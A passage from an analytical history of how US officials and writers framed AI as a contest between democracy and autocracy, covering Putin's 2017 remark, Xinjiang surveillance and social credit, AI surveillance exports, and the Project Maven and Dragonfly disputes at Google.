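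Congress's own researchers described the remark the following spring. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Congressional Research Service report of 26 April 2018, Hoadley and Lucas (2018) wrote that Putin had "publicly announced Russia's intent to pursue AI technologies". They put this straight after China's plan to lead the world by 2030, treating a remark to pupils as comparable to a cabinet document with targets. They left out Putin's sentence about monopoly and cited a Wired article, which they dated three weeks before he spoke. Russia probably did intend to pursue AI, as most large countries did, but Putin had made a prediction and a conditional promise, not announced a programme. A later edition of the report kept the claim about intent.

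*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published in the Texas National Security Review in May 2018, opens with Putin's remark. It quotes his words about AI's opportunities and threats but ends the quotation at "ruler of the world". The article credits Putin with bringing AI from Silicon Valley and the basement of the Pentagon "to the forefront of international politics". This overstates his role, since Robert Work's speeches and China's plan came before the remark.

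Members of Congress were meanwhile arguing on other grounds that AI leadership was a contest between democracy and autocracy. In September 2018, after a series of hearings, Will Hurd, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on information technology, and Robin Kelly, its senior Democrat, published *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly 2018). They were especially worried that the United States might fall behind an authoritarian rival in AI, and they named Russia and China as examples. Citing a CNAS web page on autonomous weapons, they said such regimes had paid little attention to the ethics of AI in warfare and would probably not have rules against its more aggressive uses. The argument for a contest between regimes depends on a claim like this about how autocracies would behave, which Putin's remark did not include.

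Defense Secretary Mark Esper linked Putin's remark to the contest between democracy and autocracy in a speech to a Pentagon conference on AI on 9 September 2020. In *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, he said Putin had declared that "whichever nation leads in AI" would rule the world. He did not mention Putin's sentence about monopoly or his promise to share. He said Putin intended to use any advantage to expand Russia's influence and "chip away at the sovereignty of others". As evidence, he cited Russia's combined use of drones, cyberattacks and artillery in Ukraine, and its plans for autonomous vehicles and submarines. After discussing Chinese surveillance, he concluded that the contrast between the United States and its two rivals "couldn't be clearer". He said American leadership on AI would promote liberty, democracy, human rights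 and the rule of law.

Esper could cite Russia's attack on Ukraine and China's use of AI against its own citizens. But his evidence about Russia concerned its foreign policy and weapons, and nearly all his evidence about how an autocracy governs with AI came from China. Putin's sentence linked the two countries by making it sound as though both governments had announced the same goal.

### A talk to schoolchildren, or a statement of ambition

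There are good reasons not to read much into the remark. Putin was encouraging teenagers to take up science and technology, which gave him reason to make the subject sound important. Russia had no national AI strategy at the time. He also did not sound as if he was planning to dominate the world when he toured the Russian technology company Yandex three weeks later. As its head explained what AI could do, Putin asked when it would "eat us", according to Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed*.

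The young audience is a weaker reason for dismissing Putin's remark, because the Russian state takes such lessons seriously. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the education ministry changed its patriotic curriculum at the last minute so that pupils could study Putin's latest statements on AI. The wartime curriculum was more tightly political than the 2017 event, but in both cases the state used a lesson to address the country.

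Putin later said much the same thing to adults. On 30 May 2019, he held a meeting on AI policy at a Moscow school for programmers set up by the state and the bank Sberbank. TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019) reports that he said that if someone gained a monopoly in AI, "the consequences are clear to all of us - they will rule the world". He also called technological leadership a field of global competition. This version is narrower than the one from Yaroslavl because it ties ruling the world to a monopoly in AI rather than just a lead. It makes the warning about monopoly part of the main point, so quoting the Yaroslavl remark without that warning leaves out something that mattered to Putin.

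Putin's practical goal at the meeting was "technological sovereignty", the ability to develop the AI Russia needed without depending on foreigners. He said the economy, the quality of life and the defence of the state all required it. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) lists his proposed means, including retraining programmes, better patent protection, new laws and more private investment. He offered to talk personally to any hesitant company.

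Putin approved the strategy by decree on 10 October 2019. The decree, available in English as CSET's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation on the Development of* (2019), ordered a federal project on AI, annual progress reports, and funding in each budget from 2020 to 2030. It is far better evidence of intent than anything he said in Yaroslavl, though it came two years later. In public, he also stated a more modest aim than ruling the world. At an AI conference in Moscow, he said Russia could become "one of the global leaders in AI", according to the venue operator Expocentre.

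In later speeches he often presented Russia as the country at risk of domination. He warned against a Western monopoly, as GZERO Media reported in *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*, and promised a more ambitious strategy. In another speech, which the Moscow university HSE summarised, he said that most AI platforms were foreign and that Russia needed its own "sovereign AI". These statements suggest that he really thought AI would shape the balance of power, and that he wanted above all to keep Russia from depending on rivals. That should not reassure Russia's neighbours, because a government that expects sanctions has good reason to want its own technology before it goes to war.

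### Russia's standing in AI

Russia did not have the means to achieve the AI leadership Putin described. Quartz noted in 2017 that the country had little presence in mainstream AI research. TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019) reported that a deputy prime minister said in May 2019 that the planned federal project might cost around $1.3 billion over six years. That is a little over $200 million a year, about a fifth of what the US government had spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Tianjin's AI fund was nearly four times as large as the project. These figures leave out private and military spending, but American companies were spending far more than their government, so adding private money would probably widen the gap.

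Six years after the strategy, the US Army's Transformation and Training Command still judged that Russia's AI sector "is lagging" (T2COM 2025). It contrasted this with Russian leaders' demands for more ambitious military uses. That April, Putin had called for AI in automated military command systems and had again spoken of "whoever masters these technologies first". Part of the difficulty may be political. Fox News reported that Russia's strict disinformation laws could lead developers to avoid sensitive subjects and so hold back their models. If so, autocracy made it harder for Russia to build AI as well as, on Work's theory, to fight with it.

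Gregory Allen, who had co-written a Harvard study of AI and national security, told Axios in 2017 that Russia's weakness in AI should not reassure Americans. Russia had never led in internet technology either, he said, yet its hackers had cut off power in Ukraine and disrupted the 2016 American election. He expected AI to automate much of the skilled work of breaking into networks, make forgery easy, and make precise long-range drones available to any buyer. This is a strong argument for worrying about Russia, but it undercuts Putin's remark, which had caused much of the worry. If a country can do great harm with AI that it has bought or copied, leading in AI is not enough to rule the world, and the United States could stay well ahead of Russia and still need better defences against it.

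## Surveillance in Xinjiang and the idea of digital authoritarianism, 2018–2020

Putin had not said what an autocracy would do with a lead in AI, and until 2018 Americans had little evidence about it. Robert Work had offered a hypothesis about armies, and the White House had claimed in its 2017 strategy that China rated its citizens' loyalty. Then reports emerged of mass detention in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, supported by cameras, phone searches and police databases. Writers soon called this kind of rule digital authoritarianism, meaning governments' use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people, and the export of the tools for it.

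The term "digital authoritarianism" covered three arguments that people often conflated. The most limited was that AI makes autocracies stronger at home. Some writers added that China exports its tools of control and, with them, its political model. The most sweeping argument was that AI inherently favours central control over open societies. Each argument needs its own evidence. Police cameras in Xinjiang are evidence of how Beijing treats Uyghurs, but they cannot show that Zambia will become more like China if it buys the same cameras.

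### From "liberation technology" to digital authoritarianism

Earlier writing about the internet and autocracy had been more hopeful. In *Liberation Technology*, the political scientist Larry Diamond credited the internet and mobile phones with helping citizens to speak out and organise protests. He also noted that autocrats were learning to use the same technology, and expected political organisation and strategy to matter too. In 2011 the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon described China as a case of "networked authoritarianism", in which people could argue about a great deal online while the Communist Party kept control. AI made the prospect look worse, because software can sort through the video and messages that a state collects, which are far more than its officials could ever look at.

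In July 2018 Nicholas Wright set out the new idea of digital authoritarianism in full in *Foreign Affairs*. Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* (2018) described him as a British neurologist who studies AI and politics. Wright started from the common belief that a large country could either repress its people and stay poor or free them and grow rich. He thought AI might remove the need to choose. Software could block political discussion while letting through the information that businesses need. Governments could combine phone data with tax, medical and criminal records to predict who might dissent. People who knew they were being watched would censor themselves, as East Germans had under the Stasi, and some who acted loyal for long enough would become loyal. Better data might even make central economic planning work.

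Wright thought such a system only had to look plausible for some countries to try it, since communism and fascism had collapsed only after thorough attempts to make them work. He did not claim that it would succeed in the long run. His forecast of a new ideological contest is therefore hard to refute, because even the system's eventual failure in China would not count against it. He had good evidence that Beijing was trying to build one. It had spent at least $196 billion on internal security in 2017, 12 percent more than the year before, and he cited the passage in its AI plan about using AI to "grasp group cognition". But this evidence did not show that software could predict dissent, which was still a forecast in 2018.

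Wright made the regime claim more fully than anyone discussed so far, and he expected the contest between the two systems to define the century. But he barely made the policy claim, and he thought the West could do very little to change China's course. He wanted democracies to limit their own surveillance, break up and regulate the big technology companies, and help undecided countries build systems that keep personal data separate. Breaking up the companies that led American AI research would be unlikely to help the United States stay ahead in AI. In a talk that October, summarised in NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018), he urged the United States to set an example and stay active in writing standards for internet governance.

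### The police app in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, provided the most detailed evidence of how the Xinjiang police used their data. Since late 2016, the Chinese government had subjected 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region to mass detention, political indoctrination and restrictions on movement. Credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to a million. The police ran a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, supplied by a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. Officials entered data through a phone app, and the system sent them orders to investigate people.

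Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but not the records themselves or how the central system processed them.

The app collected personal details such as height, blood type, political affiliation and car colour, and linked them to the person's national identity number. It listed 36 types of people who needed special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. The central system raised an alert when someone used more electricity than normal, used a phone registered to another person, or stayed abroad "too long". Officials also had to look out for people who avoided using their front door or did not socialise with their neighbours. Donating to mosques and preaching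 without permission also counted as suspicious, but most of the listed behaviour had nothing to do with religion and little to do with terrorism. After an alert, an official would visit and question the person or their relatives, and some of the people flagged by the system ended up in the camps.

Much of this needed no advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to work through simple rules, such as ordering an investigation when a car's driver was not its registered owner. Some of the cameras supplying the database could recognise faces, and the app could check a face against an identity card. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used more complex analysis, but thought the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. The system also needed a lot of labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials and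 employees of state bodies to visit and watch families, and one official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

Xinjiang is strong evidence that the type of regime affects how a state uses technology at home. In a democracy, independent courts, newspapers or opposition parties might have stopped such a programme, and China had none. But Xinjiang gives little support to the idea that leadership in AI is what matters. China built the platform with fairly ordinary software, a vast police force and methods of control that date back to Mao, at a time when American companies and researchers were ahead in AI. A larger American lead would not have prevented it. Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, even supplied DNA sequencers to the police while the authorities were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65.

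### Social credit

Many accounts of digital authoritarianism discussed China's social credit system alongside Xinjiang, but they were much less reliable about social credit. Wright wrote that the system would compute "an integrated grade" for every citizen's conduct. The White House had made a similar mistake in 2017. The state's blacklists mainly named people who had disobeyed court judgments, for instance by not paying debts, and only some cities gave people points. The government had set 2020 as the date for a full system, but no national score for citizens appeared that year.

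Part of the confusion came from Sesame Credit, a voluntary service run by Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It gave users scores from 350 to 950. They could raise their scores by giving to charity, buying nappies or befriending people with high scores, and a high score could save them the deposit on a hotel room or a rental car. The serious penalties, including bans on air and rail travel, came from the state's blacklists. Shahbaz (2018), in *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, a survey by the American democracy group Freedom House, complained that much of the reporting had conflated the two. Combining them gave the mistaken impression that the government graded everyone and punished those with low scores.

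The blacklists did real harm. Shahbaz reported that activists had lost their freedom of movement after criticising government policies, and that the authorities could demand Sesame Credit's data. The exaggerated parts of the story were the single score and the role of AI, since courts can blacklist debtors without machine learning. The story persisted, and in June 2026 an article in the Small Wars Journal, a military affairs publication, still cited "China's integration of AI within its Social Credit System" as a sign that science fiction had foreseen the authoritarian police state.

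### The blacklisting of October 2019

Human Rights Watch had asked foreign governments to impose sanctions and export controls over Xinjiang. On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a list of foreign bodies that exporters need a licence to supply with American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), covers Xinjiang's public security bureau, 18 of its local branches and its police college. It also covers eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the voice recognition firm iFlytek. The bureau would presume against granting licences for most goods.

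The bureau justified this by citing the organisations' role in repression, mass detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Muslim minorities. It made no argument about who was ahead in AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations* noted that this appeared to be a new use of the list against companies, because the alleged abuses did not otherwise involve goods subject to American export rules. It also described the decision as one of a series of measures that year against Chinese technology companies, including Huawei and supercomputer makers, so human rights may not have been the only motive.

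Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross did draw a contrast between political systems. According to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*, he said the decision would keep American technologies, "fostered in an environment of individual liberty and free enterprise", from being used for repression. But the rule only restricted what Americans could sell to Hikvision, which could still sell its own cameras. At about this time, IPVM, a research firm that specialises in video surveillance, noted in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that an American shop was selling online the same model of facial recognition camera that Hikvision used in Xinjiang.

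### Facial recognition and protest in China

Xinjiang shows what the Chinese state was willing to do, but it doesn't establish whether AI made the state more secure. Four economists, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, tested this across China. They catalogued 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that local governments bought more facial recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

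The second result is harder to establish, because the places that buy cameras often have the most unrest, and a simple comparison could make cameras look as if they cause protests. The economists got round this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather in the streets but has nothing to do with politics. They found that weather that favours protest led to less of it where the police had already bought facial recognition than where they had not.

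This is the best evidence that AI strengthens an autocracy at home, and it covers much more of China than Xinjiang. Its figures on unrest, however, come from a database compiled from news reports, and Chinese censors keep many protests out of the news. Fewer protests also do not guarantee a regime's survival. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government soon gave up the policy. And because the study covers only China, it cannot show whether AI helps autocracies more than it helps democracies, which the outcome of a contest between the two systems would depend on.

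### Whether the model travels with the tools

Shahbaz made the main case that China was exporting its way of governing. Chinese officials had held training sessions or seminars on media and information management with people from 36 of the 65 countries Freedom House studied, and Chinese firms had supplied 18 of the 65 with surveillance systems that used AI. CloudWalk, a Chinese company, had agreed to build a national facial recognition database in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe would send the company data on millions of citizens, which would help its software recognise darker faces. When the survey came out, Hong Kong Free Press (2018) quoted Freedom House's president, Michael Abramowitz, as saying that China was "exporting its model of censorship and surveillance".

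Shahbaz also cited a statement of intent, which China's AI plan does not contain. In October 2017, Xi Jinping described China's path as "a new option for other countries" that wanted to develop faster and keep their independence. Shahbaz took this to include China's management of the internet. His evidence that the seminars changed anything was weaker. Vietnamese officials attended one in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law much like China's. But Vietnam is a one-party communist state and may well have wanted such a law anyway. Shahbaz acknowledged that it was not always clear what happened at the seminars.

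Much of the repression in the same survey had nothing to do with China. Russia had pioneered requiring popular bloggers to register as if they were news outlets, and India, a democracy, led the world in shutting down the internet, with more than 100 reported shutdowns in 2018. Wright cited Yitu's sale of wearable facial recognition cameras to Malaysian law enforcement early that year as an example of China exporting its model, but in May Malaysians voted out their government. A few cameras could hardly have decided the election, but the case shows that a sale proves little about the buyer's politics.

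In September 2019 the Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a broader count, an index of AI surveillance in 176 countries by Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who had worked on democracy and human rights. He had already written about how AI was changing repression (Feldstein (2019), *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*). For the index, he and a group of volunteers searched news reports, company documents and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019, for evidence of three kinds of system: facial recognition, "smart policing" software, and "safe city" platforms that join cameras and sensors to a command centre.

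At least 75 countries were using one or more of these. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies, chiefly IBM, Palantir and Cisco, supplied 32. Chinese systems were only somewhat more common in Belt and Road countries (36 of 86, or 42 percent) than across all the countries in the index (36 percent). The buyers' political systems mattered less than the term "digital authoritarianism" suggests.

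| Political system | Countries using AI surveillance |
|---|---|
| Advanced democracies | 51% |
| Electoral and illiberal democracies | 41% |
| Electoral and competitive autocracies | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 37% |

Feldstein concluded that a country's type of regime poorly predicted whether it would adopt AI surveillance. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had the technology. Some democracies got surveillance technology from Chinese companies. Marseille was building a surveillance network with ZTE, and Huawei had given the French town of Valenciennes a system to show off its product. But Feldstein wrote that autocratic and semi-autocratic governments were more prone to abuse these systems, and that the quality of a country's government was the most important factor in whether it used them for repression.

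The index records whether a country has AI surveillance, not how much it has or what it does with it. A country with an AI camera network in one town is therefore counted the same way as China, with its surveillance in Xinjiang. Democracies probably score higher partly because their governments and newspapers publish more. IPVM found that some of the sources described ordinary cameras with no AI, including models from 2009, and that the list of key companies for China left out Megvii, which did 95 percent of its business there. Feldstein corrected several of the errors. IPVM also thought he had underestimated the spread of the technology, because Hikvision was selling cameras with AI in virtually every country.

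That criticism bears on one of the index's more alarming findings. Freedom House counted 18 countries with Chinese AI surveillance in 2018, out of the 65 it studied. A year later, Feldstein counted 47 among the same 65. Some of that rise was probably real, but the counts came from different researchers using different methods, and would have differed even if no country had bought anything in between.

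Beraja and his co-authors had better data for testing whether politics affects the trade. Their working paper *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* uses a database that, according to *China is exporting its AI surveillance state*, covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition AI from China. They found no such bias in these countries' imports of AI from the United States or of other advanced technologies from China, so neither price alone nor a general habit of buying Chinese goods can explain the pattern. Brookings' *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* notes that the pattern applied especially to countries with political unrest or no AI investment of their own.

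In a revised version from April 2025, Beraja and colleagues (2025) report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, as well as more likely to buy it from China, and that they are especially likely to do so after unrest. This does not contradict Feldstein's table, which also counts systems supplied by a country's own companies, because a rich democracy can buy surveillance AI at home instead of importing it.

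The economists also found that the imports coincided with a broader decline in the buyers' political institutions, and suggested that China might be exporting its surveillance state. But a government that faces protests may buy cameras, jail its opponents and weaken the courts all in the same year, and it might have jailed opponents and weakened the courts even without the cameras. There is good evidence that China's tools go disproportionately to repressive governments, but much less evidence that the tools cause the repression.

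In his later book *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), which includes detailed studies of Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia, Feldstein similarly concluded that imported tools mostly speed up repression already under way, and that a country's own politics determine how its government uses them. Speeding up repression can still do a great deal of harm. In *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022), Feldstein warned that unregulated AI surveillance threatened to widen gaps in the rule of law when democracy was already declining, and that open societies were adopting it too.

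### Whether AI favours central control

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a more general argument in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, published in *The Atlantic* in October 2018 (Harari, 2018). He treated democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers them in one place. In the twentieth century no central office could process everything it collected, which is one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. Machine learning may change this, because it works better with more data. A government that put complete records on a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million. In Harari's example, a state that ordered everyone to hand over their DNA would gain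 a huge advantage in medical research.

Harari's argument implies that autocracy is an advantage in using AI, whereas Work had called it a handicap. But the argument assumes that more data leads to better decisions, which is doubtful. Jeffrey Ding estimated that China's wealth of data did not make up for its weakness in the other ingredients of AI. The data that a dictatorship collects may also be poor. Wright expected people under constant watch to imitate model citizens, and the better they did so, the less their rulers would learn about what they really thought. In Xinjiang, the police app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those who fell short could be punished, so they had good reason to fill in the forms even when they had found nothing. Central control was also incomplete. Human Rights Watch saw signs that the platform was not connected to police databases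 elsewhere in China.

The best evidence on Harari's side comes from the 2021 version of Beraja and colleagues' study of unrest, which found that AI firms with government contracts went on to innovate more for commercial customers as well as for the state. Political control can therefore help an autocracy's AI industry. But the finding concerns facial recognition, which police states are unusually keen to buy. In the trade data, China's advantage was larger in surveillance AI than in other frontier technologies. An autocracy that was better at AI in general should have had a broader lead.

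Harari's argument also fits badly with the idea of a contest between democracies and autocracies. His main example of existing surveillance was Israel's monitoring of Palestinians in the West Bank. In 2017, Israeli security forces arrested a Palestinian labourer there after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "hurt them". Israel is a democracy, but Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote in its elections, so its political system did not protect them. And if AI favours tyranny, a democracy that wins the race to develop it may still damage its own institutions. Harari feared a technology that could manipulate people's feelings, whether its owners were in San Francisco, Beijing or Moscow.

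That same month, *Wired* editor Nicholas Thompson and political scientist Ian Bremmer linked the fear that AI would help authoritarian governments to the rivalry between the United States and China in *The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All*. They saw the cold war itself as a danger and wanted the two countries to keep cooperating. Others took the idea of rival systems as a call to compete. In an article excerpted in Democracy Digest's *System Rivalry*, Eileen Donahoe, who ran a Stanford programme on digital policy, wrote that democracies should stop treating the problem as separate repressive apps and recognise that they were competing with a whole model of government. The Biden administration later described the problem in much the same way, though evidence from the buyers suggests that many wanted the apps and already had their own model of government.

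## The dispute over Project Maven and the appeal to American values

Writers on digital authoritarianism had warned of what autocracies would do with AI. Between 2018 and 2020, American officials added a positive claim to this framing, that AI built in the United States carries democratic values. They were partly responding to Google employees who did not want to help the US military analyse drone video.

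### Google's contract and the employees' letter

Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017, near the end of his time as deputy secretary of defense. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven used machine learning to identify vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Google supplied some of the technology. The New York Times noted that the programme could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. Google said in March 2018 that its work was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News.

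That did not satisfy the staff. By early April more than 3,100 Google employees had signed *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They objected to "military surveillance" for the US government that might have lethal results. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, and they made no exception for democracies.

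Dozens of employees resigned in May. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and on 7 June it published its AI principles. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that the company promised to avoid projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. The pledge was less than the employees had asked for, because Google said it would still work with the military in other ways.

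### "We're the good guys"

Google had also announced an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017, and in August 2018 journalists revealed Dragonfly, its secret plan to build a censored search engine for China. Critics could now accuse the company of turning down its own country's military while seeking business in an autocracy.

Pentagon leaders made this accusation at a Senate hearing on 14 March 2019. *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, transcribes the exchange. Hawley, a Republican, asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that helped the Chinese government. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, said he had not "heard the word refuse", but that Google lacked willingness to support the Pentagon's programmes. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs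 of Staff, said Google's work in China was "more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military". He said he had told technology companies that "we're the good guys in the values that we represent", and that the American system had allowed them to thrive.

Dunford also made an argument that did not depend on values when he said a week later, according to AMU Edge, that helping the Chinese military to advance was "not in U.S. national interests". Donald Trump made only this kind of argument in a tweet quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*: "Google is helping China and their military, but not the U.S. Terrible!"

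The investor Peter Thiel, who chaired Palantir, a supplier of data software to the military, made the most serious accusation that July. In a speech quoted by the blogger Gruber (2019), he asked whether Chinese intelligence had infiltrated Google and called the company's decision to work with China's military rather than America's "seemingly treasonous". According to *The question of ‘patriotism’ in U.S.-China tech collaboration* (Su, 2019), Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin replied that he and Trump had met Pichai and found no evidence that Google was working with China's government or military. Su adds that critics accused Thiel of stoking tensions with China to benefit his own business.

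On 1 August, Thiel (2019) made a more careful case in *Good for Google, Bad for America*. He called AI a military technology, and by AI he meant computer vision and data analysis, not the "sci-fi fantasy" of machines that rival humanity. He therefore found it "shocking" that Google had opened a laboratory in China while ending a Pentagon contract. He quoted Ash Carter, Barack Obama's last defense secretary, who said that people working in China could not know whether a project was for the military. Thiel also wrote that the Communist Party's constitution obliged everyone doing research in China to share it with the army, which is an exaggeration. The constitution only lists military-civil fusion among the country's development strategies.

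Thiel relied on the power and rivalry claims and barely used the regime claim. He mentioned Chinese censorship and the Party's "commitment to domination", but he never used the word "democracy". He described Google's talk of benefiting the world as a way to "evade responsibility for the good of the country". His complaint could apply equally to a laboratory in any rival country, whatever its political system.

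The comparison between Maven and the Beijing laboratory was also uneven. Maven was a military contract, while the laboratory did what the executive who opened it called "basic A.I. research". Neither Dunford at the hearing nor Thiel in his article named a Chinese military project that had used Google's work. Carter's warning still has some force, because a company cannot control what its former employees do next. But Google published much of its AI research, so the Chinese military could read that work wherever the researchers were based.

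### The employees' answer

Google's employees had addressed the charge of a double standard before Dunford and Thiel made it. In August, The Intercept (2018) reported on a staff letter that cited the company's new AI principles in objecting to Dragonfly. The principles ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The staff wrote that Dragonfly had gone ahead anyway, and that this showed the principles "alone are not enough".

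That November, Google employees (2018) joined Amnesty International in asking the company to cancel the Dragonfly search engine. They objected to any technology that helped the powerful oppress the vulnerable, "wherever they may be", and wrote that their opposition was "not about China". They warned that Dragonfly would make Google complicit in the oppression of Uyghurs, women's rights advocates and students. They also listed Maven among the year's disappointments. Because these employees opposed the company's work for both governments, the charge of hypocrisy does not fit them, though it may fit Google's executives.

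Like the employees, the White House and many senators wanted Google to drop Dragonfly, as Fortune (2018) noted. But the officials saw the project as a reason for Google to work with the Pentagon instead, while the employees saw it as another case of a powerful government asking for a tool it might abuse.

In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper put a harder objection to companies, one the employees had not answered in their letters. He argued that armies will use AI whatever Google decides, and that Beijing can force Chinese companies and universities to help. If only engineers in democracies can refuse, their refusals weaken only democracies. This is a good argument against a general boycott of military work, but a weaker one against a single company's decision, since the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Companies' freedom to refuse was also part of what the Pentagon said it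 was defending, and Esper called it "the virtue of our free enterprise system".

### Pence's speech and the February 2019 documents

The White House had already brought Google into its case against China. On 4 October 2018, Vice President Pence (2018) told the company in *On the Administration's Policy toward China* to "immediately end development" of Dragonfly, which he said would strengthen censorship. He did not mention Maven. He said that China had built an unparalleled surveillance state, "often with the help of U.S. technology", and that the hope that engagement would make China freer had "gone unfulfilled".

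Pence mentioned AI only once, when he said that the Communist Party aimed to control 90 percent of the world's most advanced industries, including AI, through its industrial plan Made in China 2025. The plan's best-known target, that China supply 70 percent of its own core components and materials by 2025, was much narrower.

More importantly, he linked the two halves of the regime claim, a state's conduct at home and its effect on the world. "As history attests", he said, "a country that oppresses its own people rarely stops there". He then listed Chinese loans, ports and diplomatic pressure abroad. These are evidence that China was seeking influence, but not that repression at home was the cause. Myanmar's generals oppressed their own people for decades without trying to reshape the world, and many democracies have used loans and pressure to gain influence.

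Four months later the administration published two documents on AI within two days, and they differed markedly in tone. President Trump signed one of them, *Executive Order 13859* (2019), on 11 February. It directed federal agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, open more government data to researchers, train workers and help write technical standards. It also called for a plan, which could be classified, to protect the American lead from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It did not name China or mention democracy or authoritarian government.

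The order uses the phrase "American values" four times, each time alongside civil liberties and privacy, and mostly in passages about using and regulating AI at home. Only one sentence connects values to the contest abroad. In it, the administration wrote that American leadership was of "paramount importance" to security and to shaping AI's development worldwide in line with "our Nation's values, policies, and priorities". This is a version of the policy claim, but any kind of government could say the same about its own values.

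The Department of Defense was blunter the next day, in the public summary of its AI strategy. It named China and Russia, and said their military investments in AI included uses that raised questions about human rights and threatened the "free and open international order". It said rivals wanted to define the technology's future according to their own values and "societal models", and warned that if the United States failed to adopt AI, the results would include "growing challenges to societies that have been built upon individual freedoms". This was a large change from the 2018 defense strategy, which had not connected AI to the authoritarian model at all. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted the contrast with the executive order and treated the strategy as a pitch to technology companies.

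The department also promised to consult academics and companies and then publish its own ethical principles. The timing suggests a connection with Google. Shanahan had approved the classified strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), the same month Google announced its withdrawal. The Center for Public Integrity thought the department was releasing the summary to answer both critics who found it careless about the risks of military AI and critics who found it too slow against its rivals. By appealing to values, the department could assure worried engineers that it had scruples and present those scruples to hawks as a reason to move faster.

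### Esper's speech and the Pentagon's principles

Esper made all four claims in one speech on 5 November 2019, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He said the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years", and that China and Russia were in the race. He argued that China was using AI to tighten its "authoritarian grip over its people", while the United States would offer "a vision of AI that upholds American values". The United States therefore had to "get there first", he said. He told companies with doubts about military work that the real question was "whether we let authoritarian governments dominate AI, and by extension the battlefield".

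He had strong evidence for the regime claim, mainly Chinese surveillance, but not for the power claim. He described a Russian attack in July 2014 that combined drones with artillery and killed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers within minutes, but he did not say that AI had played any part in it. He later compared AI to the space race, in which "whoever gets there first is going to dominate", and said that, apart from Sputnik, the United States had largely got to space first. But the Soviet Union launched both the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and the United States then overtook it, which suggests that a country can arrive second and still win.

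Esper had just received the department's promised ethical principles from the Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that Eric Schmidt chaired. The board had spent 15 months on them, starting soon after Google's withdrawal, and had consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The board's *AI Principles* described the United States as competing with "authoritarian powers" whose uses of AI broke the legal and moral norms of democratic countries. It built on the Pentagon's existing ethics, which it said reflected "our democratic norms and values".

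The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, listed in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Its use of AI was to be:

- responsible, with people exercising judgment and remaining answerable for the systems;
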